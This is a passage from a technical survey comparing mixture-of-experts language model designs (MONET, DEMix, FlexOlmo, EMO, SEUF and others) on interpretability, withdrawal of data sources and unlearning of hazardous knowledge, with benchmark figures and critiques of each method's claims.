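Park and colleagues show some impressive examples of experts that distinguish two meanings of the same token. One responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". But an expert that they list under biology responds to "tortoise", "tortilla", "tortured souls" and "agricultural machinery", so it seems to respond more to fragments of spelling than to animals. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't measured how many of the experts have a single meaning.

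*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, which introduced MoE-X, reports a less favorable result from a chess experiment. The researchers trained small models on records of games and measured how well the best single feature in each model identified facts about the board, on a scale from 0 to 1. A dense model scored 0.356. PEER scored 0.323 and the two versions of MONET scored 0.312 and 0.283, so all three were less interpretable than the dense model by this measure. An ordinary MoE layer with eight experts scored 0.424, almost the same as MoE-X at 0.428.

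The researchers suspect that MONET and PEER did badly because their experts share row and column scores and so can't act independently. The researchers were promoting a competing design, and they scored individual neurons, whereas Park and colleagues labeled whole experts. Even so, the test is evidence against the idea that more and smaller experts always make a model easier to interpret.

MoE-X keeps a few large experts and makes the neurons inside them sparser. In the chess model, a different activation function reduced the number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. On a second chess measure, how well the features together reconstruct the board, MoE-X scored 0.840 and the ordinary MoE model scored 0.734. In language tests, its perplexity was slightly worse than an ordinary MoE model's at the smaller of two sizes (19.4 against 18.4) and slightly better at the larger (14.8 against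 15.4). These experiments were about interpreting a model and did not test removing knowledge from it.

Informal follow-ups to MONET have had mixed results. One group that trained models with ever smaller experts was discouraged at first, because single experts picked out little that you couldn't find by clustering hidden states. The group later found that experts respond to more abstract functions than the clusters capture. Another independent researcher found MONET easier to train than PEER, because each training step adjusts more of its parameters, but neither design worked well without a small ordinary feed-forward layer alongside it. Experts that always run together could also perform a joint function that you would miss by testing them one at a time.

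Later work on legible designs has stayed small. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained a 274-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. Each of the 768 experts in a layer reads the whole hidden state but can change only one of its 768 numbers, a different one for each expert. A language model described what each number responds to, and the researchers scored how specifically the descriptions fitted. Their model scored 0.523, compared with 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for a standard MoE model. Prediction error was 2.42 for the legible model, 2.45 for the dense model and 2.22 for the standard MoE model, which used only 3% more compute per token than the legible one. The legible model therefore lost most of the improvement in prediction that experts gave the standard MoE model.

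## DEMix and FlexOlmo: one expert per named data source

MONET had to search for its biology experts after training. It is simpler to choose each expert's data before training. The expert trained on court opinions is then the court-opinion expert, and nobody has to infer that label from its behavior.

### DEMix: a label instead of a router

In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues trained language models on text from eight sources: newswire, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news sites, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. Every feed-forward layer has eight experts, one per source. Each training document has a label for its source, and all its tokens go to that source's expert. The model therefore has no router to train, and it doesn't need load balancing because each expert gets the same amount of text. All eight sources share the attention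 layers and the embeddings, which are the tables that convert tokens to numbers.

The largest version had an average perplexity of 13.8, the same as a dense model with the same training budget. It did better than the dense model on computer science papers (12.2 against 13.5) but worse on Reddit (30.6 against 28.4), web pages and news sites. Those three sources cover many topics, so their experts probably would have benefited from training on text from other sources too. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that strict labels are "too rigid".

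New text may have no label, or fit several. DEMix can then weight the experts by how well each has predicted the text so far, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(j \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid j)\,P(j)}{\sum_k P(x \mid k)\,P(k)}$$

Here x is the text so far, P(x | j) is the probability that expert j assigns to it, and P(j) is the probability of source j before reading any of it. Suppose there are only two experts, legal and news, with equal P(j). If the legal expert assigns a passage three times the probability that the news expert does, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. On eight kinds of text from outside the training sources, mixing experts this way gave a perplexity of 17.0, compared with 21.1 for the best single expert and 17.8 for the dense model.

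### Removing a DEMix expert

In a smaller model, the researchers switched off one expert at a time and measured perplexity on that expert's data source. They also retrained the model with out-of-copyright books in place of that source.

| Source | Full model | Expert removed | Retrained without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
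| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing an expert had about five-sixths of the effect of never training on its source, but for medical papers it had only two-thirds. The rest of what the model learned from medical papers is probably in the attention layers and embeddings, which trained on every source. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, removing an expert doesn't guarantee that it removes everything the model learned from that expert's source.

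DEMix also does poorly when some sources are much larger than others. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested it on two million children's stories, treating four of the 48 topics as separate subjects and pooling the other 44. They measured what share of a dense model's training compute would have been enough for it to match each design's prediction error. For DEMix, the share was 0.18 on the separate topics and 0.25 on the pooled ones. For GRAM, their own design with a large shared core, it was 0.95 and 0.94.

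Roland and colleagues' explanation is that each DEMix expert has to learn basic language from its own data, which is wasteful when the expert has only a few stories. That fits the four small topics better than the pooled ones, which presumably had most of the text. They also blame DEMix for making every expert the same size, regardless of how much data it has.

### How FlexOlmo trains experts separately

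FlexOlmo avoids this problem by starting every expert from a model that has already learned basic language. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, designed it for data owners who can't hand over their data. For example, privacy law may stop a hospital from sharing records, and a publisher may license its articles only for a fixed period. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody should need access to all the data, and that removing an expert should completely remove its data from the model.

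Training works as follows:

1. Ai2 trains a dense model with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert to every layer. It starts as a duplicate of the public model's feed-forward network.
3. The owner trains the new expert on private data. The original feed-forward network, now called the public expert, stays frozen, as do attention and everything else from the public model.
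4. Ai2 puts the public expert and all the owners' experts side by side in one MoE model.

Because every new expert learns to work with the same frozen public expert, the experts also work reasonably well with each other. In a test with four sources, the average score was 46.7 with this method and 38.8 without it.

The router also consists of separately trained pieces. Each expert has its own row of numbers, which the owner first sets by averaging numerical summaries of 1,000 documents and then trains against the public expert's frozen row. During this training, the router prefers expert i to the public expert when

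$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

where x is the token's hidden state, rᵢ and r_pub are the two rows, and bᵢ is a negative number. Suppose the public expert scores 1.0 and the news expert 1.3. If bᵢ is −0.5, the news expert's score drops to 0.8 and the public expert wins. The handicap is meant to make each expert claim only text that closely resembles its own data. This matters because the owners' experts never compete with each other until someone combines them.

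To withdraw an expert, Ai2 deletes its feed-forward networks and its rows in the router. The other experts need no further training.

In the FlexOlmo experiments, the researchers acted as all the data owners, using seven sources: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. The sources ranged from 10 billion tokens for Reddit to 202 billion for creative writing, and each expert trained on 50 billion. The final model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active when four of the eight experts process each token. More than half of the model is therefore active, compared with about a twentieth of DeepSeek-V3, so FlexOlmo loses most of the compute savings that made MoE models popular.

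### Scores against joint training and earlier methods

The researchers made their most detailed comparison with four experts: public, mathematics, educational text and code.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, adapted | 40.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
| Separate models, parameters averaged | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Separate models, predictions averaged | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
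| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint MoE, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint MoE, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo beat every earlier method for combining separately trained models, but mathematics accounts for more than four-fifths of its lead over the best of them. It also beat a jointly trained MoE model that used the same compute but was trained on only half as much text. When the joint model was trained on all the text with twice the compute, it beat FlexOlmo by 3.7 points. Some of that gap comes from the extra compute, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the data apart.

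With all eight experts, the average score on a wider set of tests was 52.4, up 24% from the public model's 42.4. Shi and colleagues report a gain of 41%, which matches neither this result nor the 30% rise in the four-expert test. The public model could barely do mathematics or write code, and without those two categories the gain in the eight-expert test drops from ten points to about six.

An outside evaluation in *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) was less favorable. It combined the public expert with six of the seven specialist experts, because the one for educational text isn't publicly available. The average score over six groups of general tests was 45.5 with four of these seven experts active and 41.3 with all seven. Shi and colleagues' figures for the same six groups average 47.5 for the public model alone and 52.2 for the full FlexOlmo. The missing expert and differences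 in testing may explain some of the gap, but the result is a reason to doubt that adding specialists always leaves general ability intact.

### What withdrawing an expert does to scores

Shi and colleagues tested the withdrawal of a data source by removing the news expert. The model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

However, the news test probably couldn't have shown a large loss. The public model alone scored 76.0 on it and the full model scored 80.7, so a drop of less than five points would put the full model back at the public model's level. In the test, a model continues an article from its first 32 tokens. Another language model grades the continuation for journalistic quality, coherence and clarity, so a model could forget many facts from the news and still do well.

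Removing the mathematics expert would be a more revealing test. The public model scored 8.2 on mathematics and the full model 48.5, so most of the mathematical ability should disappear. Other abilities might go too, because an expert can improve abilities outside the subject of its training data. Trained on its own, the mathematics expert scored 45.6 on the BBH reasoning tasks, compared with 35.7 for the public model.

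### When withdrawal really removes the data

Training on news never changed FlexOlmo's public expert or attention layers, so deleting the news expert deletes the parameters that learned from news. This guarantee doesn't depend on test scores. DEMix can't offer it because its shared parameters were trained on every source.

The guarantee only holds if no other expert trained on the same text. Shi and colleagues designed their sources not to overlap, but real sources often do. If a Reddit user pasted a newspaper article into a comment, the Reddit expert may have learned from it, and withdrawing the newspaper's expert wouldn't change that. An owner also can't recall copies of an expert that other people have already downloaded.

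An optional last step slightly weakens the guarantee. The researchers improved the router by tuning all its rows together on public documents that resembled the private data. They chose these documents with classifiers trained on the private data. Removing the news expert after this step may still leave a faint influence from the news data in the other experts' rows. Skipping the tuning keeps the guarantee strict but lowers the eight-expert model's score from 52.4 to 51.3.

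Sharing an expert also risks leaking its data. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave models the first 32 tokens of each, and checked whether any of ten continuations nearly matched the original. This happened for 0.7% of documents with FlexOlmo and 1.6% with the mathematics expert on its own. It also happened for 0.1% with a model that had never seen the data, since some text is easy to guess. For sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which puts a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about its training examples.

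### Cheaper training and smaller experts

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) describes an earlier method that independently trains a full copy of a model on each source. The developer then turns the copies' feed-forward layers into experts and averages their other parameters. According to *A Survey on Model MoErging* (2024), the combined model then trains on a mixture of all the sources. This requires access to all the data, and deleting an expert afterward doesn't guarantee that the model loses what it learned from that expert's source. Shi and colleagues used only public data for that final stage, which may be why the method did poorly in their comparison.

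Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended FlexOlmo's approach to post-training with a method called BAR. They made separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Adding a subject means training one new expert and the router. A developer who instead adds four subjects one at a time and retrains on all the subjects so far each time does 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 rounds of subject training, compared with four for BAR.

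BAR averaged 49.1, close to the 50.5 from retraining on everything. But its chat score was 38.7, compared with 43.2 after full retraining and 48.9 for the original model.

BAR needs less training compute, but it makes the influence of an expert's data harder to remove completely. Keeping all the shared parts frozen didn't work in post-training. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use when the embeddings and output layer were frozen and 46.4 when they could change. During reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, BAR lets all the shared parts change, then averages the different versions. If someone later deletes the mathematics expert, the attention layers still contain some of what they learned from mathematics. The developer could average the remaining versions of the shared parts and retrain the router, but only if it had kept every version.

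FlexMoRE reduces the memory experts need. A full-size FlexOlmo expert has 4.3 billion parameters, which is too many for some of the groups that might use one. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes a Danish project whose partners include hospitals and public bodies, many of which have limited hardware and data they can't share. Pirchert and colleagues, who are part of that project, stored only a compressed version of the difference between each expert and the public one. This cut the model from 33.3 billion parameters to 10.8 billion, and with four experts active its average score rose from 45.5 to 47.2.

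Compression improved the scores, possibly because it pulled the experts back toward the public model and undid some of the damage to general ability. The news expert shrank by 99.96%, but the tests didn't include news writing, so they don't measure how much the compressed expert kept of what it had learned from news.

### The limits of named sources

Someone has to sort the data before training, and Ai2 acknowledges that FlexOlmo's structure is only as good as the categories chosen in advance. FlexOlmo's sorting also involved some guesswork, since a classifier was used to label web pages as news or creative writing. EMO, a later Ai2 model, groups documents without labels.

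A category is also hard to divide later. Suppose ten hospitals train one expert together, and then one hospital leaves. The other nine would have to train a new expert, because the old one mixes what it learned from all ten. Giving each hospital its own expert would solve this, but at full size the ten experts would total 43 billion parameters.

Removing a whole source suits a data owner, but often not a developer who wants a model without detailed knowledge of pathogens. Deleting FlexOlmo's academic expert would remove what the model learned from academic papers, although the web pages, educational texts and Reddit posts may also discuss viruses. The developer would have to find the dangerous passages in every source and set them aside for a separate expert before training.

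## EMO: experts grouped by document

FlexOlmo needs someone to sort the training data into named sources before training starts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead uses the boundaries between documents, which most training sets already have. Because a document usually sticks to one subject, all of its tokens must share a limited set of experts, and the model learns which documents should share which experts. The trained model still works on a given subject when most of its experts are missing. Sewon Min also described the approach, under the name ModMoE, in a conference talk, *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*

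### How a document gets its pool

In an ordinary MoE layer, the router picks experts for each token separately. During training, EMO first narrows the choice for the whole document:

1. The router gives every expert a softmax weight for every token, as usual.
2. The layer averages these weights over all the tokens in the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. These experts are the document's pool.
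3. For each token, the layer sets the weights of experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one again.
4. The k experts with the highest weights in the pool process the token.

In symbols, for a document of T tokens, where pₜ(i) is the weight of expert i for token t and S is the pool:

$$S = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right), \qquad \hat{p}_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in S} p_t(j)} \ \text{ for } i \in S$$

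Suppose a document has three tokens, the layer has four experts, d is 2 and k is 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Token 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Token 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

A and B have the highest averages, so they form the pool. An ordinary model would have sent token 2 to C, but here the token's weights become 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so B processes it. B therefore has to learn to handle it, which makes the document's pool a little less dependent on other experts.

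The average includes text after the token being processed, so it can't be calculated while the model is generating text. The restriction applies only in training. Afterward, the model runs with all its experts or with a subset the user chose in advance.

### Why the pool size is random

A small pool forces a document's tokens to share a few experts, while a pool containing every routed expert makes the model an ordinary MoE. The researchers first fixed the pool size, d, at 32, then drew it at random for each document, from 8 (the number of experts that process each token) to the full set. The table shows MMLU scores for both versions after 130 billion tokens of training.

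| Pool size in training | 8 experts kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

The model trained with a fixed pool size did worse with all its experts than with a quarter of them, because it had never learned to use more than 32 at once. Training with random pool sizes solved this problem and also improved results at every other size.

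Balancing load over only a few documents at a time could undo the grouping, so EMO balances over many documents, as Qwen does. Training was also more stable this way.

### ModuleFormer, an earlier attempt

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had also tried to get usable subsets without labeled data. They added a term to the training loss based on entropy, H, which is high when a choice is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated:

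$$L = -H(m) + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} H(m \mid x)$$

Here m is the choice of expert and X is the set of tokens in a batch. Minimizing L spreads the batch over all the experts while concentrating each token's routing probability on fewer of them. But nothing in the formula connects one token's routing to the next's, so the router could assign each word in a biology article to an expert with near certainty and still use every expert by the end of the article.

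The ModuleFormer models performed as well as dense models that had about four times as many active parameters. ModuleFormer also made a smaller coding model by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter version on Python code, with an added loss term that favored using fewer experts, and then deleting the experts that the model rarely used. This could remove 40% to 50% of the parameters without lowering the model's score on HumanEval. Because ModuleFormer divides attention into modules too, attention can be pruned in the same way.

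For comparison, Shen and colleagues deleted whole layers from the same model, which worked much worse. They didn't prune a standard MoE model, so the result doesn't show that their loss term made pruning possible. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, it did no better than a standard MoE model and got much worse with fewer than 40% of its experts.

### Whether the full model matches a standard one

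EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about one billion are active. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and eight experts process each token. The researchers trained it on a trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase with a falling learning rate. They also trained a standard MoE model with the same architecture on the same data, so the comparison is much cleaner than most in this field.

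EMO's developers say that it matches the standard model when both use all their experts. Ai2's announcement of the model, *EMO* (2026), likewise says that modularity "does not come at the cost of full-model performance". The scores are close but don't quite support these claims.

| Test suite | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion tokens |
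|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five tests with written answers (Gen5) | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

EMO is behind on the same four of the five suites in both pairs of models, and the gap on Gen5 is 1.8 points in each pair. Gen5's five tests have about 40,000 questions in total, so chance variation in the questions can't explain that gap, although chance variation in training still might. After a trillion tokens of training, EMO is one point behind on average across the five suites.

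EMO performs only slightly worse than a standard MoE model. In the shorter runs, the standard model beat a dense model with the same number of active parameters by 5.2 points on average, and EMO beat it by 4.5. EMO therefore kept most of the performance gain that developers want from experts, unlike the legible model that Mankash and colleagues built. But EMO loses a similar amount, about one point, when it runs on a quarter of its experts, so it seems inconsistent to call that a match while counting the gap with the standard model as a loss.

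### Running the model on a subset

To build a subset of experts for a subject, the researchers ran the model on sample questions, ranked each layer's experts by average routing weight, and kept only the top few. They did this for 16 subject areas of MMLU and 13 of MMLU-Pro, and for GSM8K. With 25% of the experts, EMO's scores fell by about one point, compared with about ten for the standard model. With 12.5%, EMO's scores fell by about three points and the standard model's by about 15.

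The table gives EMO's scores by number of experts kept. The last column is for a standard model that switched to EMO's method only for the final 50 billion tokens of training.

| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MMLU, late switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
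| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

Small drops can be misleading when a model doesn't start far above guessing. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so EMO starts 17.8 points above guessing and is still 14.9 points above it with 16 experts, which keeps more than four-fifths of the margin. A 15-point drop would take the standard model from 42.4% to about 27%, barely above guessing. On GSM8K, where guessing doesn't help, The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent* reports that the standard model falls from 13.9% to 4.9% with half of its experts.

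The late switch worked better than I would have expected, given that routing patterns form early in training. With 32 experts, the switched model lost 3.5 points on MMLU, compared with about ten for the standard model. A developer with a finished MoE model might therefore get part of the benefit without retraining from scratch.

Choosing the experts takes very little data. One sample question was enough if the prompt also included a few worked examples. Easy-EP, a more elaborate selection method, helped the standard model when it kept many experts, but couldn't make small subsets work well. EMO did about equally well with either method. With randomly chosen experts, its scores quickly fell to the level of guessing, so it matters which experts remain.

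The averages leave out the "other" category in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which collects questions that fit nowhere else. In the shorter runs, EMO's subsets did worse on this category than small models trained from scratch, though they matched or beat those models on the named subjects. The researchers explain that a mixed category doesn't test the use of experts for one task, which is fair, but the result does mean that a small subset suits a narrow application and not a general assistant.

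Ai2 mainly promotes EMO to users as a way to save memory. Many people can't host a model with trillions of parameters, and a hospital or a coding company may need only part of what such a model can do. Keeping 32 of EMO's 128 experts leaves roughly four billion parameters, which take up about 8 GB at 16 bits each, compared with 28 GB for the full model. Computation per token stays the same, because eight experts still process each token.

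Apple's *Stepped MoE* (Kundu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same memory problem differently. The model is built for devices with little memory, so it keeps its experts on disk and loads a new selection after every segment of text. The first 12 layers determine the experts for all later layers, which lets the device load those experts while it is still computing. With three billion active parameters, the model scored 62.3% on MMLU, compared with 57.8% for a dense model and 66.2% for a standard MoE model. Restricting how often experts can change reduces accuracy somewhat here too, but Apple's design does not remove any experts from the device.

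### What EMO's expert groups respond to

To see what the groups have in common, Wang, Bhagia and Min took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 training documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing weights. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, then wrote a short description of each cluster. The standard model's clusters had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's covered subjects such as health, news reporting, US politics, and reviews of films and books.

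In EMO, most tokens from one document fell into the same cluster, as expected, because training forces a document's tokens to share experts. More interestingly, different documents about health also ended up with similar experts, though the method didn't require it. This fits a 2024 finding by Fan and colleagues, described in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), that sending whole sequences to the same expert produced specialization by subject, while routing each token separately often produced specialization by syntax.

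The first tokens of documents form their own cluster, presumably because the model has no context yet. From the second token on, routing often follows a pattern that lasts for the rest of the document.

The researchers also compared expert use across 24 kinds of web page, using 20 million documents that already had labels. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two kinds of page use the experts in identical proportions and 0 when they have no experts in common. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model, while EMO's scores were generally below 0.4, especially in later layers. Early layers separated subjects poorly in both models, so different subjects share a good deal of the network even in EMO.

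### Whether the discarded knowledge is gone

If a user keeps only the 32 experts per layer that matter most for history and the model still answers history questions well, then those experts, together with the parts that every subset keeps, are enough for history. The same subset may also answer biology questions well, and someone would have to test it on biology to find out.

Wang, Bhagia and Min report each subset's score only on the subject they chose it for. They don't report the effect of deleting only the biology experts, which is what a developer worried about pathogens would want to do. No follow-up appears to have tested subsets on other subjects or tried this deletion. There is little reason to do either if the aim is to save memory, because it does no harm if a history subset retains some knowledge of virology.

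The paper suggests safety uses, but only as future work. An app for children could switch off the experts associated with gambling or adult content, and a developer could make biomedical knowledge available only to some users. The researchers present this as a possible alternative to filtering the training data, but EMO still trains on all the material and might store it anywhere in the model.

Each subset probably retains some knowledge of other subjects, because it keeps attention, the embeddings and the shared expert, all of which trained on every subject. Developers could leave out the shared expert. In a test with a fixed pool, doing so lowered the full model's MMLU score by only 1.7 points and slightly helped the subsets. Attention would be much harder to leave out.

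Randomizing the pool size lets users choose a subset of any size, but it could also spread knowledge across more experts and make that knowledge harder to remove cleanly. With sizes drawn evenly from 8 to 127, about four-fifths of documents have a pool of more than 32 experts. A biology article can therefore train experts outside the top 32 for biology, and those experts may be included in a subset for another subject or remain after the biology experts are removed.

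The poor results on the "other" category are some evidence in the opposite direction. The researchers take them as a sign that abilities are confined to particular groups of experts, since a small subset can't cover a mixture of subjects. But a low score could mean either that the facts are missing or that the subset can't use them. Fine-tuning raised the GSM8K score of EMO's 16-expert subset from 12.2% to 28.3%, slightly above the fine-tuned full model, so a subset's score before fine-tuning can greatly understate what it can do after a little training. Nobody has reported fine-tuning a subset on a subject whose experts had been removed.

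Removal tests on other MoE models have had discouraging results. In *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), removing one expert that the router had chosen did not reliably damage the related concept more than removing a comparable expert did. The model may have compensated for the loss. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) moved hazardous knowledge into new experts and still found some of it elsewhere after deleting those experts.

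In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) show what a proper test of EMO might look like. They studied Command A+, a standard MoE model with 218 billion parameters, and chose 16 experts for each of six areas: mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Before removing any experts, they published their predictions about what each group did. A group passed if removing it damaged its own area more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged any related area at most a third as much as its own.

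Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49, and on English text by about half. The mathematics group looked separate when judged by how well the model predicted correct solutions. But when the model had to solve problems itself, removing the group lowered its score by 16 points in mathematics and by 11 in general reasoning, although these tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively. Removing the code group had a large effect on how well the model predicted code, but no measurable effect on how well it solved coding problems.

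The design may have hidden real groups of experts, because the researchers seem to have removed the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, and the numbers don't correspond between layers. EMO's subsets are chosen separately for each layer, which avoids this problem. Ai2 has released both EMO and the matching standard model, so anyone could remove the biology experts from each, test both models on all the other subjects, and then measure how much biology knowledge fine-tuning restores.

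## SEUF and GRIP: unlearning inside existing experts

Ai2 trained EMO from the start to group experts by subject, but most developers have an ordinary MoE model that already contains hazardous knowledge. The usual methods for removing it combine two training signals. One makes the model worse at predicting text it should forget, such as material on cyberattacks, and the other keeps it good at predicting text it should retain.

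Researchers developed most of these methods on dense models. In an MoE model, training can satisfy the first signal by routing the hazardous text to different experts, without removing the knowledge from the experts that hold it.

### How rerouting can look like forgetting

Suppose expert A in one layer holds most of a model's knowledge about a type of cyberattack, and expert B holds none of it. Unlearning training can make the model worse at predicting text about the attack by changing A, which is what the developer wants. Or it can lower A's router score until B processes those tokens instead. Either way, the loss falls and the model starts failing questions about the attack, but in the second case A still holds the knowledge.

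The second way is often easier. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that the router, one small table of numbers, controls every expert in a layer, and found that unlearning pushes harder on the router's parameters than on the experts'. Safety training can take the same shortcut, as a later section explains.

Rerouting also damages abilities the developer wants to keep. B now receives the training signal meant for A, so it may lose what it knew. Changes to the router can also send harmless text to experts that handle it badly.

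Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first described this problem in *SEUF*. They applied four unlearning methods to Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 14.3 billion parameters, and to DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They tested forgetting on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains a model to predict the hazardous text badly. It lowered Qwen's cybersecurity score from 41.9% to 29.5%, but also lowered its MMLU score from 59.8% to 33.9%. Dense models usually lost much less general knowledge. As unlearning went on, the experts chosen for hazardous text overlapped less and less with those chosen originally.

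Freezing the router doesn't solve the problem. When Zhuang and colleagues changed only Qwen's experts, its MMLU score still fell to 32.4%. Changing experts in earlier layers alters the hidden states that a frozen router receives, so it still selects different experts.

The damage isn't inevitable, however. Jin and colleagues applied RMU, a common method that pushes a model's hidden states on hazardous text in a random direction, to the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The model's cybersecurity score fell from 57.6% to 27.5%, while its MMLU score fell only from 82.4% to 81.8%. Its score on school mathematics did fall by nine points. Some of the collapse in other studies may therefore come from the choice of model or training settings.

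### SEUF: changing one expert

SEUF stands for Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework. It starts by running the model on a sample of the hazardous text and giving each expert a score:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\Big(\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{t \in d} g_i(t)\Big)$$

Here D is the set of documents, |D| is their number, |d| is the number of tokens in document d, and gᵢ(t) is the weight the router gives expert i on token t, or zero if the expert doesn't run. The score is the expert's average weight in each document, averaged over documents. A sample of 100,000 tokens gave nearly the same ranking as the full text.

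The developer then applies any unlearning method but lets it change only the highest-scoring expert in the whole model and that expert's router. In Qwen1.5-MoE, these contain about 0.06% of the parameters, or roughly nine million.

An extra loss term, called the anchor loss, pushes the router toward continuing to choose the target expert. The anchor loss is the squared distance between the router's weights and a list with 1 for the target and 0 for every other expert. If the target has a weight of 0.6 and one other expert has 0.4, the anchor loss is (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4², or 0.32. It falls to zero if the target gets all the weight.

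The table shows percentage scores without SEUF and then with it. Before unlearning, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 38.0 on the cybersecurity questions and 55.5 on MMLU.

| Model and unlearning method | Cybersecurity (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, gradient ascent | 29.5 → 29.9 | 33.9 → 50.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU | 26.1 → 25.4 | 35.6 → 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, gradient ascent | 24.6 → 27.0 | 31.5 → 51.0 |
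| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RMU | 25.3 → 28.6 | 45.4 → 54.2 |

SEUF preserved far more general knowledge in all four cases, though forgetting was slightly weaker in three of them. It also worked on Mixtral, where gradient ascent with SEUF lowered the cybersecurity score from 52.3% to 26.1% and MMLU from 68.9% to 63.6%. On RWKU, a benchmark that tests whether a model has forgotten facts about famous people, RMU with SEUF lowered Qwen's score from 42.4 to 7.2 and hardly changed its MMLU score.

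The anchor seems to contribute little. In a test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model forgot the famous people completely with or without the anchor, and MMLU was 54.9% with it and 54.4% without. Zhuang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the half-point difference could easily be chance. Most of the benefit probably comes from leaving the other experts unchanged.

The choice of expert mattered more on Qwen than on DeepSeek. With RMU, changing a random expert lowered Qwen's cybersecurity score only to 35.1%, while changing the selected expert lowered it to 25.4%. On DeepSeek, changing a random expert lowered the score slightly more than changing the selected one (27.2% against 28.6%), but it also lowered the MMLU score by about two more points.

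That result makes it doubtful that SEUF finds where the knowledge is stored and erases it, because a single expert in one layer is unlikely to hold everything a model knows about cybersecurity. If training distorts that expert's output badly enough, every later layer receives a corrupted hidden state, and the model may fail the questions even though other experts still hold the answers.

### Whether one expert is enough

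Zhuang and colleagues found that unlearning damaged the model more when they changed more experts. With gradient ascent on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU accuracy was 51.0% after they changed one expert, 46.5% after they changed six in the same layer, and 25.7%, about the level of guessing, after they changed six in different layers.

In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue instead that hazardous knowledge is spread over several experts, so making the model forget enough by changing only one takes longer or more aggressive training, which harms the rest of the model. Their method, TRACE, changes every expert that the model uses unusually often for hazardous text.

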